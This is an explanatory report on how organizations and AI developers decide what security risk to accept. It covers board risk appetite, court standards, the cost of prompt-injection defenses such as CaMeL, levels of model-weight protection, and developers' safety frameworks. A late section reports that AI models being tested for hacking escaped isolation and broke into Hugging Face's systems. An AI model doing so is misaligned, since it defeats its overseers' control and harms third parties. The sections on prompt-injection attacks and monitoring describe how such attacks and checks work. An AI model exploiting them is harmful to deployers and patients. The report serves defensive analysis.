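Some projects go ahead without even a sign-off on the risk. A security manager at a financial technology start-up told Learmount that the board "preaches resilience, then rewards speed-to-market above all". Learmount reports that project teams in such companies bypass security checks to meet launch dates. How much risk employees accept then depends more on what earns a bonus than on what the board says about risk.

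Outsiders sometimes impose more discipline than the board does. One bank's deputy security chief said that "insurers ask harder questions than our own board". An insurer that requires a particular safeguard as a condition of cover is in effect helping to decide how much risk the organization accepts. Regulators can do the same. An asset manager's security chief welcomed regulation as "finally a yardstick to justify spend".

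The order in which projects reach the board matters because each one uses up some of the available risk. With 0.4% to spare, the hospital could approve an agent in March that adds 0.3%, then have to refuse a much more valuable one in June that also adds 0.3%. The board could avoid this by comparing the two, but vendors and departments don't submit their proposals at the same time.

Timing also affects the decision, because boards may hear about risks late. A Fortune 500 risk executive told EY that executives "don't want to say anything until they have a solution". By the time a project reaches the board, the company may have signed a contract and announced a date, which makes refusal more expensive than it was a few months earlier. EY warns that decision-makers may leave risk staff out of important discussions because they expect to be blocked.

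A vivid example can quickly change how much risk a board will accept. The chief executive of a healthcare trust told Learmount about an exercise in which a ransomware attack stopped pathology services for two weeks, which could have killed patients. The exercise "changed the tone overnight", although the risk itself had not changed. The board may have been too relaxed before, but a dramatic scenario can also make directors overreact to an unlikely danger. A written limit on acceptable risk makes it easier to distinguish a change in the risk from a change in how directors feel about it.

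### What bank supervisors add

Banks are the main exception to these informal habits, because outside supervisors examine their risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board tells supervisors to ask how that appetite has affected a bank's actual decisions and to look for evidence, such as in board minutes, that directors did not merely "rubber stamp" managers' proposals. The US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, finalized regulations around these principles in 2014, according to Archer, a vendor of risk-management software.

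The best evidence of how this works comes from Australia, where banks, insurers and pension funds must have a board-approved risk appetite statement. ASIC, the country's corporate regulator, interviewed 60 directors and executives at seven large financial companies and obtained more than 29,000 documents for its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019). The study concentrated on the risk of breaking laws and rules, not on cybersecurity, but both risks are hard to measure in money.

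All seven companies had a risk appetite statement, and their managers often exceeded it. At one company, all three financial risks stayed within the appetite throughout 2017 and 2018, while two of its three non-financial risks were outside it the whole time and the third was close to the limit. At another, 62% of the non-financial risk measures were outside the appetite or approaching its limit in September 2018, compared with 6% of the financial measures. One of that company's risks had been outside the appetite for 30 consecutive months.

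ASIC concluded that boards were tacitly accepting more risk than they had approved, partly because risk was poorly measured. Directors at two of the companies either could not explain the measures in their company's risk statement or understood them inconsistently. At one company, the chief risk officer doubted a measure and expected to abandon it, while the director who chaired the risk committee defended it and said there were no plans to drop it.

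Some risk appetite statements promised full compliance with every law, a standard that companies knew they did not meet. A hospital could make the same mistake by announcing that it has no appetite for security breaches. Every AI agent carries some risk even after it is secured, so the hospital could follow its statement only by refusing all of them. Managers would soon ignore the statement, and it would not help them choose between a safe agent and a dangerous one.

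Two of the seven companies had measures that warned them before they reached a limit. At one, an "amber" warning meant the board should discuss the risk, and "red" meant managers had to act to reduce it. The hospital could set amber at 0.8% and red at 1%. The agent with clerks approving every change would then have triggered amber and a board discussion, while the agent as offered would have triggered red and required managers to act.

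ASIC wants boards to consider stopping an activity when managers have no timely plan to bring its risk back within the company's appetite. Several companies said they could not find people with the skills to fix their problems. ASIC said a board facing such a shortage must consider changing the company's operations. One company said it would change how it provided certain products if it expected to be outside its risk appetite for long. By the same reasoning, a hospital that cannot hire enough security staff for its AI agent would have to consider limiting what the agent does or withdrawing it.

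The Australian findings are from before 2020, and ASIC noted that several companies were already improving. They still show that a written risk appetite and a supervisor are not enough to make a company stop. Financial limits probably worked better because banks had measured those risks in detail for decades and could often reduce them quickly by selling assets. The security risks of an AI agent are much more like the non-financial risks, for which the limits failed.

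### Why courts rarely punish a badly judged risk

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed the best-known rules on directors' oversight. Shareholders who think directors neglected a risk can sue them on the company's behalf. These suits are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company.

Directors face liability if, in bad faith, they fail to set up a system for monitoring important risks or fail to act on known warning signs, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* explains. Bad faith means consciously disregarding their duty. Directors who took a risk seriously but misjudged it were careless at worst, and Delaware lets companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

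A 2021 hacking case shows how lenient this standard is. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Marriott's directors after hackers took the personal information of 500 million guests, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021).

The other case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), followed an attack in which Russian hackers used SolarWinds' software to reach the company's customers. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed that claim too, even though cybersecurity was critical to SolarWinds' business. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, and the court held that the committees' poor reporting to the full board did not amount to bad faith.

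Morris James notes that the Caremark claims that survive an early motion to dismiss have generally involved violations of law or regulation. Directors therefore have more to fear if their company breaks a safety rule when operating an AI system, because shareholders then have a much stronger case than if the company had bought too little security where no rule required more.

A claim about the Boeing board's oversight of aircraft safety survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). By then, the board had created an aerospace safety committee after two 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people. Shareholders sued again after a panel blew out of a Boeing jet in midair in January 2024. The court dismissed the new claim on 13 August 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes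 the decision as protecting boards from second-guessing based on bad outcomes.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI oversight (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). If courts apply the existing Caremark standard to AI, directors who discussed the email agent, heard that it would bring the risk to 1.2%, and approved it anyway would probably not be liable for the resulting loss. Directors who never asked about security, or who ignored repeated warnings about it, would be more likely to be held liable.

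The standard gives boards reasons both for and against writing down their risk appetite. A documented limit helps show that directors made an honest effort. But *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that shareholders often build these claims from the company's own records. A board that sets a limit of 1% and then receives two years of reports showing 1.5% has created evidence against itself. Some boards may keep their appetite vague for that reason, although the EY survey did not cover this.

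Under Delaware law, directors owe their Caremark duty to the company and its shareholders, so an outsider's injury matters in such a case mainly because of the losses it causes the company. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI agent could not bring a Caremark claim as a patient and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

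## What does it cost to secure an AI system, and what risk is left?

A hospital that deploys an AI agent pays to limit what an attacker can do through it. The developer of an advanced model also pays to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Neither organization can currently buy complete protection.

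### Why spending cannot remove prompt injection

Prompt injection got its name in 2022 from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C explains that language models have no equivalent fix because a model receives the vendor's instructions, the hospital's request and a stranger's email as a single stream of text, and only predicts the next token, or word fragment, in that stream.

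Developers can mark outsiders' text as data, filter out messages that look like attacks, or train a model to favor its operator's instructions. These defenses make each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

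David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker might gain direct control of every tool the model can use. Money spent on limiting those tools reduces the damage when an attack succeeds.

### What the deployer pays for

The hospital's bill for the email agent would have six main parts:

- Restricted authority. Someone has to decide which records and fields the agent may change, write the rules, and update them whenever the work changes.
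- Isolation. Engineers separate the agent from the hospital's other systems so that an attacker who hijacks it cannot go further.
- Human approval. Clerks spend time checking changes before they take effect.
- Monitoring. The hospital logs what the agent reads, writes and does, and pays someone to investigate. Failed actions deserve attention because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.
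- Testing. Specialists attack the agent before launch, and again when the vendor changes the model.
- Lost usefulness. The protected agent is slower and fails at some tasks that an unprotected one could do.

Human approval gets less reliable the more the hospital uses it. Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions may start saying yes to everything. A clerk who has approved 300 correct address changes in a morning may well approve the 301st without reading it.

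Organizations can easily leave lost usefulness out of a budget because they aren't billed for it. Researchers have measured this loss most thoroughly for CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The "privileged" model receives the user's request but never text from outsiders, and it writes a short program listing the steps needed. The "quarantined" model extracts information from the outsiders' text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

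Suppose a clerk asks the agent to enter the new addresses from today's email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model find each patient's name and new address, and updates the address field. If a message says to delete an allergy warning, the agent doesn't delete it, because the program has no step for doing so and the message cannot add one.

An attacker could still supply a false address, and the hospital would send a patient's letters to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security policies. One policy might let the agent change an address only when the message comes from an email account already in the patient's record, and require it to ask a clerk otherwise. The hospital has to write and maintain these policies, and an inattentive clerk could still approve a false address.

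The design gets its security from fixing the plan in advance, which is also its main weakness. An outside clinic might email that its updated medication list is on a website and that the reader must first request a login code. A clerk would follow those instructions. CaMeL can follow them only if the privileged model had included those steps in the plan before anyone opened the email.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a wider set of designs that make the same trade by deliberately preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

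### How much usefulness the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five language models, using a setup in which one agent took the user's request and passed parts of it to specialized agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, one of their two benchmarks. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

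Suppose the hospital's agent could complete 80% of its tasks without protection and would save $300,000 a year. If savings fall in proportion to completed tasks, losing 13.4 percentage points would cost about $50,000 of those savings, and losing 21.6 points would cost about $81,000. The true loss could be larger, because someone has to notice each failure and redo the work.

Some failures are hard to notice. Peters-Gill and colleagues found cases in which one agent could not get the requested data and instead returned data for a different period or piece of equipment. The fixed plan continued unchanged. A hospital agent that made the same mistake might copy an old medication list into a current record, even without an attacker.

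To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model on a second set of tasks. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but the reduction varied widely by model. CaMeL cut the success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, an older model, but only from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. None of the attacks on GPT-5.5 worked even without CaMeL.

In tests against standard attacks, CaMeL reduced the strongest models' usefulness by 13 points and added almost no protection. A benchmark can measure the lost usefulness fairly well, but it measures the benefit only against the attacks it includes. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapted to their targets have beaten every leading model tested in a large exercise. The hospital would be giving up usefulness mainly for protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

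The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent treated a stranger's text as data but then included it in its instructions to the next agent, which trusted it. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped all of these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered usefulness on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. They ran both versions without security policies, so their results leave out the cost of writing policies and the work lost when a policy blocks an action.

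### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL does much worse when the agent has to decide what to do as it goes along. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark, require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks that all do, and put helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a request to log in, among the malicious ones. These are some of their results for the model GPT-4o:

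| Defense | Method | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outsiders' text as data | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an attack | 10% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

The other three models in the main comparison also completed no tasks with CaMeL, though they completed between 10% and 60% without any defense. An agent that completes no tasks is secure, but it is no more useful to the hospital than having no agent.

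Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to resist injected instructions, had the best balance in the study. It completed 55% of the tasks, but 9% of attacks succeeded. That risk might be tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but a hospital using one to edit allergy records would have to depend on its other safeguards.

Li and colleagues designed every task to need a change of plan, so 0% is close to a worst case. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which rules out the human approval a hospital could add. The hospital should find out how much of its email resembles these tasks. Most address changes follow a pattern that a program can anticipate, but a referral can contain almost any request.

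The hospital may also have an old records system that software can operate only by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work this way. The privileged model writes a long program with branches for the screens that might appear, and the quarantined model identifies which one appeared.

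The design reportedly retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. A hospital that cannot tell which attempt was correct should expect a result closer to 28%, although stronger models may do better.

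Some risk still remained. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a request to accept cookies, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for dismissing such requests. The attacker misled the agent about which step to take, without adding a new one. Versions of this attack, and another attack that used subtly altered images, also got past additional checks.

### Computing costs

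CaMeL also needs more computing, though estimates of how much vary widely. AI vendors commonly charge by the token. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that for agents under attack, CaMeL used on average about 4 times as many input tokens on one model and 11 times as many on another. The average task took 105 to 165 seconds instead of 11 to 14. For agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues measured 1.9 times as many tokens, or 6.6 times as many with an additional check by other models.

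These multiples would add little to the hospital's spending compared with the cost of human checking. If computing cost 2 cents per email, an invented figure, the agent would cost $4,000 a year to run on 200,000 emails. A tenfold increase would bring that to $40,000, a tenth of the $400,000 the hospital would pay people to check the agent's changes in the earlier examples. The delay would hardly matter for address changes either, though it would for an agent that talks to patients on the phone.

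### What it takes to protect model weights

The developer's problem is theft. Stealing the weights spares an attacker the cost of training, which was a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen model costs very little by comparison. RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organization, interviewed 32 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and set out five levels of protection. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, summarizes level 1 as defense against amateurs. Each higher level includes the measures of those below it:

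- Level 2 adds protection against more capable outsiders but not against insiders. The developer applies the industry's best practices throughout the company and keeps the weights on a few monitored systems.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker has to defeat two independent layers of security.
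- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers. It requires four independent layers, with critical protections built into hardware because the developer can no longer trust software alone.
- Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. It requires eight layers. Except when the model is serving users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

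The higher security levels also reduce the developer's productivity. At level 5, for example, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Some of the experts said weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

The experts also disagreed about a level 4 measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. The slower limit would also restrict customers, because the system could serve only 2,500 conversations at once if each sends out 400 bytes of text a second. Some thought developers could impose useful limits with little harm to legitimate use, and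 others thought the limits would be harmful and ineffective.

### Can a developer buy the highest level?

In 2024, RAND judged that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". Developers could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products then on sale. Some of the necessary equipment had yet to be developed. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

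More recent sources give timelines for level 5 protection but not its price. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. An undated essay, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. The essay puts most AI companies at level 2 or 3. The speaker in *Security* gives a similar personal estimate and adds that a few companies are perhaps starting on level 4. Both estimates are hard to check because companies do not publish their levels.

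Level 5 is therefore unavailable at any price to a developer deciding today whether to build a model that a hostile state would badly want. It may be available, but extremely expensive, to a developer planning a data center for 2029. Even that is uncertain because the experts disagree. Some told RAND that level 3 would be enough against every attacker, and others said that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

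A developer that protects its model weights can still lose its technological lead if others learn the methods and know-how behind its models, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). An employee could give some of these away in a short conversation, which an isolated network would not prevent.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies will spend less on security than would be best for society, partly because some of the harm from poor security falls on people outside the company.

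### OpenAI's 20% estimate

Developers must also monitor what their own models do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the compute needed for the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) being monitored. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on monitored inference would spend about $20 million more on monitoring.

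Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or sabotage. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

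OpenAI's monitoring system covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all use with tools. A spokesperson said the 20% compute overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what monitoring adds to a customer's bill, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

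The figure also omits much of what security cost OpenAI that summer. It covers computing but not the staff who respond to alerts, the engineering to isolate research systems, or the work that stood idle. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" from its new security standards but gives no number. When it published the estimate, a significant number of research workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Because OpenAI is racing its competitors, those delays may well have cost it more than the monitoring.

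### Which organizations can afford these costs?

Whether an organization can afford security depends on how each cost grows as well as on the total:

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Isolated systems and secure data centers | Mostly fixed |
| Additional computing and automated monitoring | Use |
| Lost usefulness | Use, since people must redo each failed task |
| Access rules and testing | Authority, since each permission needs a rule and a test |
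| Human approval | Use and authority |

In this invented example, a hospital spends $1.50 in clerical time to handle each email. With an AI agent, it spends 20 cents per email on computing and monitoring and 50 cents on a clerk's approval, a saving of 80 cents. Isolation, access rules and testing cost $160,000 a year regardless of email volume, so the hospital needs 200,000 emails a year to break even, before counting the expected loss from attacks that still succeed.

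A group of hospitals with 600,000 emails would gain $320,000, while a rural hospital with 60,000 would lose $112,000. If a vendor built most of the protection into its product and this cut the rural hospital's fixed cost to $30,000, that hospital would gain $18,000 instead.

Extra volume doesn't help when each email loses money. If the agent is allowed to edit allergy records, a pharmacist might have to approve each change at $1.40 instead of 50 cents. The hospital would then lose 10 cents on every email, and if fixed costs were the same, the large group would lose more than the rural hospital because it handles more emails.

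Developers face the same division. Only a company with very large revenues could recover the cost of data centers built to level 5. A 20% monitoring charge takes the same share from small and large developers, but it can still make a low-margin product unprofitable. A service that earned $1.15 for every dollar of inference would go from a 15-cent profit to a 5-cent loss if the internal figure applied to it.

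Greater capability can also lead a developer to monitor more of its work, as happened when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The total cost then rises even if the rate stays at 20%.

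## What do AI developers' policies say about security they cannot afford?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards a model of a given capability requires. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all have one, but none of the six has committed to declining a model because securing it would cost more than the model is worth. Most have committed to holding back a model that lacks adequate safeguards, whatever the reason, so a developer that could not pay for the safeguards would have to hold the model back unless it changed its mind about what was adequate or rewrote the policy.

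### Six frameworks compared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared AI developers' safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature, but notes that each policy approaches risk differently.

The table below compares six developers' policies on the same four questions. For Anthropic, it uses version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. For OpenAI, it uses the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI added in May 2026. The other four rows describe 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

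| Developer | When does it hold back a model? | Does cost appear? | Who decides? | Do rivals' actions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals are well protected | Yes, in a commitment to match rivals' safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Yes, they trigger its commitments |
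| OpenAI | No release at "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", development also halts until it has set a standard | Not as a condition | The chief executive or a person they designate; a board committee oversees | Yes, it may lower its requirements under three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | No general release until it finds the case for the model's safety adequate | Not as a condition | Internal governance bodies | Yes, its adoption of the framework may depend on others |
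| Meta | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk | Yes, as a limit on security measures | A leadership team | Yes, it asks whether its model uniquely enables a harm |
| Microsoft | It pauses if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Not as a condition | Executive officers or their delegates | Yes, it considers what existing tools already allow |
| xAI | No release if the model fails set limits on certain tests | Not as a condition | Staff responsible for each risk; no final decision-maker named | No explicit clause |

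### Where cost appears

Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to an affordability test. When a model poses a critical risk, Meta stops developing it and restricts access to a small number of experts. Meta also protects the model against theft, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The most dangerous models could therefore have weaker protection than Meta knows how to build, because better protection would cost too much. A thief could still take a model after its development stops.

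Microsoft's rule makes no such allowance and requires the company to pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. Like the US procedure for authorizing federal systems, the rule does not distinguish between a safeguard nobody has invented and one that costs too much.

OpenAI sets no spending limit either, but its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, tries to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

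Suppose a model would bring in $300 million, but the safeguards its developer's framework requires would cost $400 million. A developer that followed the framework would not release the model, even if the framework never mentioned cost, because releasing it with the safeguards would lose $100 million and releasing it without them would break the rules. But the developer could also conclude that $200 million of safeguards was sufficient. Most frameworks leave room for this because "sufficient" and "adequate" have no fixed meaning, and the developer, which would save $200 million, is the one interpreting them.

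### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of safeguards for models of a given capability. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

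That promise worked somewhat like HSE's upper limit on risk. Anthropic had to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did, and the promise had no exception for safeguards that were too expensive.

Anthropic could change what counted as adequate security. In May 2025 it removed two groups, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, from the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant protection against either group. It argued, for example, that the biological and chemical threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft was. The change made the standard easier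 to meet, and no outside body had to approve it, though Anthropic did not cite cost and its reasoning may well be right.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

On security, Anthropic's policy recommends much more for the industry than Anthropic plans to do itself. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that could replace the scarce experts now needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing it. It expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which is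 meant to protect against state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic itself plans to use protections at least as strong as its existing level 3, apply them to more uses, and work with policymakers to detect such threats early.

Another threshold covers AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic again recommends security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to research "moonshot" security projects, log and analyze all its critical development work, and test its safeguards more aggressively. It expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks but does not guarantee how safe AI this advanced would be.

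Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet that goal. The roadmap is meant to win resources for work that can conflict with the company's immediate commercial priorities, so Anthropic evidently expects security to compete for money and staff.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, estimating the residual risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. These are benefits to the world, not Anthropic's profits, so the test includes external harm. Unlike HSE's approach, the test has no fixed limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

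### Anthropic's three commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains the promises that remain about delay. Each depends on what competitors are doing.

If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it has committed to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if adequate security would take nine months to build and Anthropic were six months ahead, it could resume before the security was finished.

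Anthropic must match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot show this.

Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment applies when a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could implement it "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the result, but does not necessarily have to delay anything.

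The upleveling commitment is the only one of the three that mentions cost. It compares a safeguard's cost to Anthropic with its cost to a competitor, whereas Gordon and Loeb and HSE compare cost with the harm prevented. Suppose a competitor spends $20 million on a safeguard. If Anthropic could build the same thing for $18 million, the commitment applies. If it would cost Anthropic $60 million, perhaps because the competitor owns its data centers and Anthropic rents, the commitment does not apply, even if the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Anthropic would still have to explain in its Risk Report why the remaining risk was justified.

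The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger either commitment, though Anthropic would still have to maintain its level 3 protections or better ones for it.

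Neither commitment to delay covers what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or nobody can tell how careful the others are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it has not promised to. After readers raised questions, it clarified in April that it is free to pause in such cases, according to its history of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026).

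### OpenAI's 2025 framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to Anthropic's old promise. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability in any of these three areas until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, because someone could steal it, or it could cause harm itself, before release. If a model reaches Critical capability in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it controls when the halt can end, although the safeguards must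 still reduce the risk sufficiently.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

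Of these, the limit on overall risk restrains OpenAI most, because being more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards would be easy. Suppose a rival gives everyone a model that can plan cyberattacks, and OpenAI's safeguards against the same misuse cost $50 million a year. OpenAI could argue that dropping some of its safeguards would add little risk because attackers will use the rival's model anyway. The argument would fail if OpenAI's model were noticeably better at hacking, because attackers would then have a reason to switch.

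In ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require a public announcement when it does this.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model does not count as less dangerous when a competitor has already released a similar one. Microsoft and Meta compare a new model with what people can already use, so their standards are more likely to slip as rivals release more models.

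### The risk acceptance step

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document covers less extreme harm, including a material contribution to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model to the risks OpenAI assesses, and sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

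Before deploying a model, OpenAI decides whether to accept the residual risk. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, allowing a safety margin. If it cannot rule out that the model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as if it has, and it says it has done this before. It then weighs the scale and probability of the remaining harm. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must document why and describe foreseeable conditions that could change that judgment.

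This resembles the hospital board's decision to set a 1% limit, except that OpenAI doesn't state what probability of a 50-death incident it would refuse to accept. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI documented a decision, but would struggle to show that it broke its own limit. The document has no clause about lowering requirements because of a rival, and it doesn't include cost among the grounds for accepting a risk.

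### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not running its monitoring on the models because it had underestimated what they could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Safety rules that depend on a model's capability can fail if the developer misjudges that capability.

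On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It let some training and evaluations of the model go ahead under its strictest security requirements. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went beyond it.

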